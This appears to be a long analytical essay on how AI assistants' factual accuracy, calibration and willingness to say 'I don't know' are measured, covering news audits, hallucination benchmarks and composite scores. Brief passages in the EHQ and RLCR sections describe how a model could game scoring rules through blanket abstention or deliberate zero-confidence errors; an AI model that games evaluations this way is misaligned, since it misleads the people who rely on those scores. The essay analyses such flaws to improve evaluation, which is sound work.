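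When an assistant searches the web, its reply depends on which pages it finds. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* describes a test by Searchable, an AI search visibility company, that used 30,000 prompts about 100 British towns and cities, covering subjects such as planning and council decisions. ChatGPT split each question into several searches, which found information on 12.3 websites on average, and used four of them in the reply. It went to council or government sources for 81.3% of questions. Its reply about the housing plan might therefore depend on how quickly the council updates its website, even if a local reporter published the result the same night. Searchable counted the sources but did not measure whether the answers were correct.

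Assistants with search also often fail to find the right pages. In the tests in *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, 38.8% of errors came from failing to retrieve the right information, and another 32.7% came from retrieving pages that were on the right topic but didn't answer the question. When the questions contained false premises, GPT-5 chose the right answer out of six only 19% of the time, barely better than guessing, while Grok 4 did so 70% of the time.

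### A developer interface or the app

The companies object when evaluators treat a model as the product. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking models about false claims just before it published articles on them. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask. Full Fact put the questions to three Gemini models, ChatGPT and Grok through their developer interfaces, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, most of the models said that an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window was real. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

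OpenAI replied that the developer interface differs from the usual ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts when it could have supplied the images. Google said that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Full Fact had sampled several Gemini models because it couldn't tell which version people were using in the app.

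Google ran its retest after Full Fact's articles were online, where a search could find them, so the retest doesn't show that the website was better all along. When Full Fact repeated its own questions after publication, several models corrected their errors, often citing the new articles. All the models that had got the Ryanair picture wrong then got it right. Some answers didn't improve, and Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor of New York. To separate the effect of the product from the effect of the date, someone would have to put each question to the website and the developer interface on the same day, before Full Fact published its article.

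### Ten weeks of the same questions

Full Fact then built a benchmark to track how answers change over time. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), its fact checkers and data scientists asked the same questions every day for ten weeks. They annotated the replies to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. According to a Turkish news report, TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the assistants were Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the testing began in mid-July.

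Full Fact scored the replies on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- **Transparency:** whether the reply expresses uncertainty, cites good sources, admits limitations and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the assistant recognizes that its knowledge may be stale.
- **Consistency:** whether the same question gets materially the same answer on different days and in different wordings.
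- **Civic responsibility:** whether replies on democratic questions are balanced and avoid amplifying misinformation.

On many questions the assistants were accurate and reliable, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive civic questions. The recurring problems were old information presented as current, missing caveats and answers that changed without reason. Several assistants gave a rule that applies in one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. They were also inconsistent in how they attributed claims to sources, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. TRT Haber gives these examples:

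| Subject | What assistants replied | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prime minister | DeepSeek named Keir Starmer on 15 September | Andy Burnham had taken over in July |
| Weekly support for asylum seekers | Several gave £8.86 | The rate had been £9.95 since June 2025 |
| England's last major football trophy | Several gave 2025 on some days and 2022 on others | The women's team won the European Championship in 2025 |
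| Small-boat arrivals, January to June 2026 | Gemini gave 12,210 on 4 August | The figure included arrivals on 1 August |

Gemini got 12,210 by subtracting the 2,316 people who arrived in July from the total up to 1 August, which was 14,526. The arithmetic is right, but the total ran one day past the end of July. A reader might notice the extra day if a reply shows the subtraction, whereas 12,210 on its own looks like an official statistic.

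Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thinks the main problem is tone, because a reply sounds equally sure whether it is right, out of date or about something that hasn't happened yet. Experiments with readers suggest this does harm because people take a plain statement as a sign of confidence. An assistant that searched well could have found all four facts in the table. One that couldn't search could justifiably say only what it had last learned and when.

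Daily repetition reveals errors that a single test would probably miss. If an assistant gives a stale answer on a share $q$ of days, independently from one day to the next, the chance of missing it in a test lasting $n$ days is

$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-q)^n$$

If an error occurs on a tenth of days, the chance of missing it is 90% in a one-day test, 48% in a one-week test and less than 0.1% in a ten-week test. The real chance is higher because stale answers probably come in runs, lasting, for instance, until an old page drops out of the search results.

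Five assistants answering 22 questions every day for 70 days would produce 7,700 replies, but those replies would still cover only 22 questions, which Full Fact chose for their public interest in Britain. The results are therefore much better evidence of how stable those answers are than of how often an assistant is wrong in general.

The criteria also make humility hard to isolate, because admitting limitations counts under transparency, along with citing sources, while recognizing stale knowledge counts under timeliness. Consistency can also be misleading, since an assistant that named Starmer all summer was more consistent than one that switched to Burnham in July. The companies' objection to the earlier trial also applies to any replies collected through a developer interface.

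### News audits

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study with the BBC in 2025. Journalists from 22 public service media organizations reviewed assistants' replies to questions about the news. The report covers accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorializing and context, and treats overconfidence as a separate problem.

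The study's best-known figure, 45%, includes replies that reviewers marked down for poor sourcing or missing context, even if they contained no false statements. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* (2025), a post by an industry analyst, overstates the finding by presenting 45% as the share of queries with wrong answers.

The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports on an earlier round, in December 2024, in which 45 BBC journalists rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity handled 100 questions. They found significant problems in 51% of the replies. The fall to 45% in the later study could reflect better assistants, but that study also drew on more organizations, countries and languages, so the 2025 report compares the BBC's own two rounds separately.

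Journalists are well qualified to judge whether a reply misrepresents a news story. But their employers have a stake in the result, since assistants use their reporting and compete for their audience. The questions newsrooms choose may also be harder, or more often about recent events, than the ones people usually ask.

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies the study, uses finer categories of failure, including fabricated facts, out-of-date information, and "inaccurate scope or generalization". Full Fact's finding about the four nations fits the last category. The distinction matters for humility because an assistant should leave out a fabricated fact, but it can fix a rule with the wrong scope by adding a short caveat, such as "in England".

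Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, used an automatic grader to cover more questions. Its *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 replies from four chatbots to 3,136 prompts. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 90% of the replies about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure, like the EBU's 45%, depends on how many kinds of fault the evaluator counts.

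Forum also reports that the most professional-looking replies, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. If so, users can't rely on polish and citations instead of checking. Forum graded the replies with its own model, though it built that model with advice from experts. Anthropic responded to the study by asking to review the underlying data.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests a narrower skill. Its audits prompt chatbots about false claims already in circulation and record how often they repeat the claims. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* explains that it normally publishes only combined results, because singling out the worst chatbot would distract from a problem that affects the whole industry. Combined results can't help a user choose a chatbot, because they hide any difference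 between a cautious one and a reckless one. In 2025, after a year of audits, NewsGuard published a special edition that identified each chatbot by name.

Over that year, NewsGuard recorded fewer non-responses and more repetition of false claims. The chatbots may only have become more willing to answer, rather than more gullible. Suppose a chatbot declines 30 of 100 prompts, repeats the false claim in 20 and corrects it in 50. If it starts answering the 30 it declined and handles them in the same proportions, it will repeat about 29 false claims and correct 71. The audit would then record over 40% more false claims, even though the chatbot's judgement is no worse. To detect a change in judgement, a reader needs to know the share of answered prompts in which the chatbot repeated the false claim.

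Users may be worse off either way. Each of the nine extra false claims misleads someone who would previously have got no answer, while the 21 extra corrections help others. An audit of false claims can't measure how often ordinary users enter such prompts. A non-response may also be a refusal under company policy, as Gemini's non-responses about the election may have been.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

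Assistants with search usually cite their sources, but Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that these citations often don't let readers verify the reply. It tested products including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity and Copilot with material from 20 news publishers, and found invented links and citations to copies of articles instead of the originals. TechSpot reports that 60% of replies were inaccurate and that the wrong ones sounded confident.

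HalluHard (2026), a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The test starts from 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The Decoder reports the results in *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

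Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it, the best result of any configuration. GPT-5.2 Thinking went from 53.8% to 38.2%. On the research questions, the improvement was much greater for one kind of failure than for the other:

| Research questions | Source doesn't exist | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
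| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, the two models cited nonexistent sources about equally often, but GPT-5.2's citations failed to support its claims far more often than the other model's did. A grader that only checked whether links worked would rate the two models about the same. For a user, an unsupported claim with a working link may be worse than one with a broken link, because a broken link raises suspicion. If an assistant cites the council's real minutes for a vote count that isn't in them, the resident has to read the minutes to discover the error.

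Errors mostly became more frequent in later turns, because the models built on what they had already written. The models repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn. Programming was the exception, possibly because follow-up questions there tend to be narrower. Most of the tests covered earlier use single questions, so they would not detect when an assistant makes a guess and later treats it as established.

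A separate experiment with 350 short questions compared invented entities with obscure real ones, such as rarely cited papers and artworks in local galleries. The models tended to abstain on the invented ones and hallucinate on the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a few fragments in the training data are enough to trigger an answer but not a correct one. A test that uses only invented entities would therefore overstate an assistant's humility about obscure real ones.

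HalluHard is closer to real use than single questions without search, but it doesn't test the apps themselves. It uses the search function that each company offers developers, and a language model wrote the follow-up questions. All the models in the table also have successors. The results still show how much question type matters, since GPT-5 Thinking with search had already reached 95.1% on SimpleQA's short factual questions.

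### An assistant built to abstain

*Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant for people who work on public policy and international development. AVA answers only from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports and links each claim to a page. When the library can't support an answer, AVA replies "I don't know", gives a short reason and suggests ways to rephrase the question. This design follows earlier research in which users found a bare refusal more frustrating than one that gave a reason or redirected them.

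AVA replies "I don't know" when it can't trace an answer to the library, even though the underlying language model may have learned the answer elsewhere. Some of these replies are needless abstentions if judged by what the model has learned, but they are correct by AVA's own standard, because its users need evidence that they can cite. A restraint rate for AVA therefore depends on what is in the library as well as on the assistant's judgement.

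The researchers followed the use of AVA for five months, with 2,259 registered users in 116 countries, and interviewed 20 of them. When AVA declined to answer and explained why, users took this as information about what it covered and as a sign that they could trust it. They treated AVA as a specialized source of evidence, which suggests that an abstention can be useful even though it doesn't answer the question. For example, a policy researcher who learns that the library has nothing on a subject can look elsewhere.

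Karnatak and colleagues also associate sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, but this is weaker evidence for the value of humility. The estimate comes from user surveys, and people who find a tool useful are more likely to keep using it. The logs contain 3,797 queries, fewer than two per registered user, so many people barely tried it. The estimate also covers the whole product, including its citations and drafting tools. To isolate the effect of the abstentions, researchers would have to give some users a version that guessed instead. Most of the paper's authors work for the World Bank, which supplied the reports.

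AVA's users are professionals with a reason to check sources, and they can turn to a general assistant when AVA has no answer. A member of the public with only one chatbot might react differently to "I don't know". Restricting the sources may still help in other settings. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends adding a database of vetted evidence for automated fact-checking, though it notes that such databases are hard to build and keep current. It also warns that its results may change as companies update their models.

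### What developers disclose

Developers can see the instructions, routing and updates that outsiders can't, so they are in the best position to report how their products behave. System cards, which they publish with new models, are an obvious place to do so. But public reporting has large gaps, including a lack of calibration results.

Companies also choose the tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created a factuality benchmark on which its own model came first. Google kept part of the test private, documented the method and accepted models from other companies. These precautions against bias make the ranking more credible, but Google still decided which kinds of factual accuracy to measure.

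Two companies' hallucination rates are comparable only if both companies count the same thing under the same conditions. In HalluHard's results, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 60% without search and about 30% with it, and Anthropic could truthfully have reported either figure. The rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per reply. If every reply makes 20 claims and one of them is false, 5% of the claims are wrong but 100% of the replies contain an error.

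If a company reports only its model's errors, readers can't tell how many questions the model declined to answer. OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison lists both errors and abstentions, but a ChatGPT user would need the same figures for the product with search switched on.

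## Reporting each dimension separately, and whether they trade off

An assistant that says "I don't know" more often answers fewer questions, so it may seem obvious that humility costs helpfulness. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Some of the answers that a humble assistant withholds would have been right.
2. Users are worse off without those answers.
3. No other reply would spare users the loss.

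Whether a withheld answer could have been right depends on the question. An assistant that declines to describe the invented Tenants' Charter withholds nothing of value, because no description could be right. But the question of who chaired the planning committee in 1963 has a right answer, which the assistant might have given. A model gets some obscure facts right and others wrong, and if it can't distinguish the two, it has to withhold right answers to avoid giving wrong ones.

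How many right answers a model has to withhold to reduce its errors depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The simulated model in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* had an AUROC of 0.71 and had to discard more than half its right answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. At an AUROC of 0.85 it would lose about 28% of its right answers, and the loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Most of the published results the paper reviews lie between 0.70 and 0.85, but they include models as old as GPT-4. Gemini 4 Carbon, which got about 59% of the AA-Omniscience questions right and 5% wrong, may well do better. The leaderboard doesn't record what Carbon would have said on the questions it left unanswered, so the number of right answers it withheld is unknown.

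The loss to users is harder to establish, because withholding uncertain answers removes wrong ones as well as right ones. Assistant B, from the discussion of calibration, has 30% confidence in half of its 100 answers, and 15 of those 50 are right. It can't give users the 15 without also giving them the 35 wrong ones. Someone who acts on every answer, and loses as much from a wrong one as they gain from a right one, is better off without all 50, while someone in a pub quiz that doesn't penalize wrong guesses is worse off. Withholding an answer therefore harms only users whose confidence threshold is below the answer's chance of being right.

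In the council vote example, the reply about the clerk's office could add the odds of approval without becoming less humble, so the claim that no other reply would help is false there. For an obscure fact, the assistant can give its answer with a hedge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* argues that hedging removes the tradeoff if "hallucination" means a confident error rather than any error. Under that definition, a model with 60% confidence in a group of answers could hedge them all, keep the 60% that are right and commit no hallucinations.

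Part of this is relabelling, because the user still receives 40 wrong answers in every 100 and has to find out which they are. The relabelling can be worthwhile when checking is easy, as it was for the builder, but only if the hedges fall mostly on wrong answers. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty did little good because that uncertainty was unrelated to its errors.

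Longer replies offer another way to avoid the loss. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method that splits a draft into claims and removes only the less reliable ones, so a reply with one doubtful date can drop the date and keep the rest. The survey points out that an evaluator can't tell whether this worked by counting only how often the model declines to answer at all.

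Humility makes an assistant less helpful when the question has an answer, the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and the user would gain more from a guess than from a hedge or a suggestion of where to look. An evaluator can measure part of this loss by varying how many questions the assistant answers.

### Risk-coverage curves

Suppose an assistant gives an answer only when its confidence $c_i$ is above a cut-off $\tau$. Its coverage is the share of the $N$ questions that it answers, and its risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

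$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c_i > \tau] \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i > \tau]\, w_i}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[c_i > \tau]}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[c_i > \tau]$ is 1 if the confidence is above the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient.

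Assistants A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. A is 60% confident in every answer, so if it must withhold half of them, it can only pick at random. B is 30% confident in half of its answers, so it withholds those.

| | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, answering everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% | 0 |
| A, withholding half | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 30 |
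| B, withholding half | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% | 15 |

A's curve is flat because withholding answers at random doesn't change the share that are wrong. To make only 5 errors, as B does, A would have to answer 12 or 13 questions and would get 7 or 8 right.

One result Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B with half its answers withheld dominates A because it has the same coverage and lower risk. It doesn't dominate B answering everything, because its coverage is lower as well as its risk. Which is better depends on the user. The same is true of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, where Fable gave more right answers but also more wrong ones.

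Moving along a curve trades coverage for lower risk. Better discrimination shifts the curve itself, so the assistant makes fewer errors at the same coverage. A developer who announces fewer hallucinations could have done either. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* therefore asks researchers to publish the whole curve and to show that, at a given error rate, their method delivers more correct answers than before.

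### Announcing a reward for abstaining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention through the prompt alone. They ask the model to give a confidence with each answer and tell it that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, including truthfulness and humility. The points exist only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

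When a model abstains, the prompt still requires its best guess, which shows whether the abstention was needless. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) also counts it as an error when a model abstains on a question it could have answered, but its definition assumes an oracle that can identify those questions. A forced guess is a practical substitute, though it will count lucky guesses as knowledge.

The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about little-known people and things. The counts are per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates and rounded.

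| Model | Answered right | Answered wrong | Withheld, guess right | Withheld, guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22 | 23 | 5 | 50 |

Some withheld answers were right, which is a premise of the tradeoff argument, but most were wrong. GPT-5 mini withheld 9 right answers and 35 wrong ones.

To test whether the prompt changes the tradeoff between coverage and error rate, Zong and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that ranks answers by stated confidence and releases the highest-ranked ones until coverage matches the prompt's. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 57.1% to 51.5% for Llama, barely changed for Gemini (33.0% to 32.2%), and rose from 32.3% to 35.5% for GPT-5 mini.

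The paper's main result is an average improvement of 28.7% in abstention quality, defined as the share of errors the model withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. That average combines gains of 78% for Llama, a small and old model, and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. When Zong and colleagues plotted all their prompts for GPT-5 mini, the results lay close to one curve, with fewer wrong answers as abstention rose, so changing the prompt mostly moved the model along that curve.

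The models also often answered when abstaining would have given them a better expected score. Under the announced scoring, answering is better than abstaining only above 70% confidence, but just 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right. It would have averaged 0.34 points per question under that scoring, less than the 0.40 for always abstaining, and the other two models would also have averaged less than 0.40.

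In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 left the share of wrong answers at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut that share to 28.5%. Since no answer could earn more than 1 point, the model should then have abstained every time, but it still gave about two-thirds as many right answers as before. A developer can use such a prompt to make a model more cautious, but can't rely on the numbers to set a particular confidence threshold.

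### Training for better discrimination

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate selector to decide which answers to release, without changing the answering model. The model, Qwen3-14B, answered questions from TriviaQA, and the selector learned from 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong. The researchers compared the selector with a filter that asks the original model whether its own answer is true.

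With a threshold of 65%, both methods released about 40% of the answers, but 23.0% of those released by the filter were wrong, compared with 16.2% for the selector. The selector therefore improved the tradeoff, reducing errors without releasing fewer answers. Its AUROC was also higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.78. With a threshold of 85%, neither method was better on both measures, since the filter released only two answers, both right, while the selector released 21% of its answers, of which 11.3% were wrong.

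The improvement carried over poorly to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At the 65% threshold, 45.7% of the answers the selector released were wrong, compared with 63.2% for the filter. Under the study's scoring rule, releasing no answers would still have been better. Terven and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to try to teach the model itself to abstain, but the results were inconclusive.

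Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had more success with training the answering model. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks for a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracts the Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model does best by stating $q = p$, and its expected reward is then

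$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. With a logarithmic penalty, deliberate errors could still score higher than honest attempts, even with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

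Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed at least one necessary paragraph from two-thirds of the questions. Separately, they trained the same model on mathematics. Each cell in the table gives the result with the usual reward, then with RLCR.

| Training set | Test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
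|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

With the usual reward, stated confidence was useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made it informative with almost no loss of accuracy, so there was little sign of a tradeoff. MIT EECS's news story *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* goes further, reporting that accuracy also held or improved on new tasks. The exception is the variant in the last row, which first learned from 500 written examples of reasoning about uncertainty. It had an even lower ECE on those five sets, 0.18, but its accuracy was only 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the examples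 made the model forget some of what it knew.

The gain in calibration was also larger than the gain in discrimination. An AUROC of 0.69 is about the level at which the simulated model had to withhold half its right answers to reach 5% errors. RLCR makes a model report its confidence, but someone still has to decide how high that confidence must be for the model to answer.

### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

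Şenol and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to score humility along several dimensions in September 2026. Their test, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions in each of four categories: invented entities, events after the training data ends, obscure facts, and documents with a value blacked out. The models answered without extended reasoning. A program then sorted each reply into one of four classes: abstention, hedged answer, right unqualified answer or wrong unqualified answer. Three scores follow from these classes. Restraint is the restraint rate, and the other two are

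$$\text{avoidance} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{wrong}}}{N} \qquad \text{calibration} = 1 - \text{ECE}$$

Avoidance is the share of replies that are not unqualified falsehoods. The calibration score uses only unqualified answers. The study combines the three into the Epistemic Honesty Quotient:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30 \times \text{restraint} + 0.45 \times \text{avoidance} + 0.25 \times \text{calibration}$$

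Şenol and colleagues fixed the weights before seeing the results. They gave avoidance the most weight because they considered an unqualified falsehood the worst outcome, which they acknowledge is their own judgement.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance | Calibration | EHQ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 (0.80–0.83) |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
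| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.79 (0.78–0.80) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.78 (0.76–0.79) |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 (0.58–0.60) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.51 (0.50–0.52) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 (0.49–0.52) |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 (0.47–0.49) |
| Nova Pro | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 (0.46–0.48) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.44 (0.43–0.46) |
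| Nova Micro | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.41 (0.40–0.43) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 (0.40–0.42) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.41 (0.39–0.42) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 (0.31–0.32) |

Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 31B have the same EHQ to two decimal places, but Gemma abstained or hedged more often, and its stated confidence was much less reliable when it did answer. The composite score would not help someone choose between them.

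The contrast between Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini is sharper. Haiku had the highest restraint of any model and middling calibration, while GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest restraint and the second-best calibration. The scores make it possible to work out how they handled the 3,000 questions:

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained or hedged | 86.1% | 28.0% |
| Unqualified and right | 2.7% | 8.9% |
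| Unqualified and wrong | 11.1% | 63.1% |
| Answers behind the calibration score | 416 | 2,161 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave about 6 more right answers per 100 questions than Haiku, and 52 more wrong ones. Şenol and colleagues see an argument for this profile, since a user could use well-calibrated confidence to decide which answers to check. But they asked for the confidence in a separate message after each answer. GPT-5.4-mini's average confidence in its unqualified answers can't have been above about 49%, because a higher average would have produced a larger ECE. A user who didn't ask for the model's confidence would have had no warning that it was this low.

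Across the 14 models, the correlation between calibration score and restraint was 0.33, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.67. The interval is too wide to establish whether the two are related, but an evaluator clearly can't infer one from the other.

Restraint and avoidance, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.990. They differ only by the share of replies that are unqualified and right:

$$\text{avoidance} - \text{restraint} = \frac{N_{\text{right}}}{N}$$

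The two scores are identical on half the test, because the scoring rules allow no right answers to questions about invented entities and blacked-out values. The scores differ much only on obscure facts, where 23.6% of replies were unqualified and right, compared with 4.8% on recent events. A test with more answerable questions would probably separate the scores further.

Because of the overlap, an abstention counts towards both restraint and avoidance, so it earns 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 of a point. A right unqualified answer counts only towards avoidance and earns 0.45, and a wrong one earns nothing. A model would therefore raise its EHQ by replacing a right answer with "I don't know", even if it was certain of the answer, unless its calibration score fell.

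An assistant could exploit this by answering one obscure question correctly with 100% confidence and abstaining on the other 2,999. Its EHQ would be 0.9999, far above Claude 5 Sonnet's 0.81. If it abstained on that question too, its restraint and avoidance scores would both be perfect, but it would have no calibration score and so no EHQ. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that blanket restraint gets perfect scores on both, and recommend pairing the EHQ with a test of answerable questions.

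The study's only such test put the blacked-out values back into the documents. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 of the restored questions right but came twelfth on the EHQ, so an inability to read the documents can't explain its low score. This control doesn't count towards the EHQ.

The other three categories have no answerable counterparts, so needless abstention is largely unmeasured. A model that answered only from supplied documents would pass the control even if it refused to answer simple factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

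The program that sorted the replies is another source of error. Two people labelled 560 of the replies by hand and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.913. The program's kappa against their final labels was only 0.414 for the four classes, mainly because it was poor at recognizing hedges, but 0.667 for separating restraint from unqualified answers. The program also understated restraint by an average of 0.14, and by less for the Claude models than for the others, which explains part of their lead. With the human labels, the same four Claude models still ranked highest, in a different order, and no model moved by more than three places. That check used only 40 replies per model.

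### Contents of a report on each dimension

A report on each dimension should start with the number of replies in each class. For hedged answers, it should also give the number that were right, which the EHQ study doesn't record. It should count refusals and failed replies separately. Şenol and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of their ranking because about a third of its answers were cut off mid-sentence. The model could have placed anywhere from sixth to last of 15, depending on how they treated those answers.

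Each score needs an interval and the number of replies behind it. The intervals in the EHQ table extend about 0.01 either side of the score, but they cover only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The grader's average error on restraint was about ten times as large. An evaluator should therefore also publish how well the grader agrees with people, separately for each class of reply and each family of models.

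Which model looks best can depend on the category. Nova Pro ranked tenth on invented entities and first on blacked-out documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities and eleventh on blacked-out documents. A company whose assistant answers from retrieved files would choose badly if it relied on the overall ranking. All four newer models in the study scored higher than their predecessors, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to reach the usual standard of statistical significance, even when every pair shows an improvement.

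Readers need results on answerable questions to judge whether restraint made the assistant less helpful. To count needless abstentions, the evaluator should include an answerable version of each kind of unanswerable question and require a guess after each abstention. If the assistant states its confidence, the evaluator can also plot a risk-coverage curve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* recommends testing other tasks too, such as coding and creative writing, because a model trained to abstain on obscure facts may also become evasive about things it knows well.

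## Combining the scores into one number

A company comparing assistants for its staff will probably buy only one, even if it has several scores for each. A composite score, one number computed from several, ranks the candidates. To compute it, an evaluator has to put the scores on a common scale, decide how much each one counts and choose a rule for combining them. Any of these decisions can change which assistant ranks first.

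Take three made-up assistants, scored from 0 to 1. (They are unrelated to the assistants with the same letters in earlier examples.)

| | Humility | Helpfulness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A readily admits ignorance but often leaves the user with nothing to act on. C nearly always gives the user something to act on but often claims more than it can support. B is in the middle on both measures.

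### Rules of combination

The usual rule is a weighted average. If $x_i$ is one of the scores and $w_i$ is its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the composite is

$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

The geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and the harmonic mean averages their reciprocals:

$$G = \prod_i x_i^{w_i} \qquad H = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i / x_i}$$

An evaluator can also report only the lowest score, or add a gate that sets the composite to zero after a serious failure. The weights in this table are equal except in the second row.

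| Rule | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.683 | A |
| Average, with double weight on helpfulness | 0.625 | 0.673 | 0.750 | C |
| Geometric mean | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.658 | B |
| Harmonic mean | 0.614 | 0.670 | 0.636 | B |
| Lowest score | 0.400 | 0.660 | 0.500 | B |
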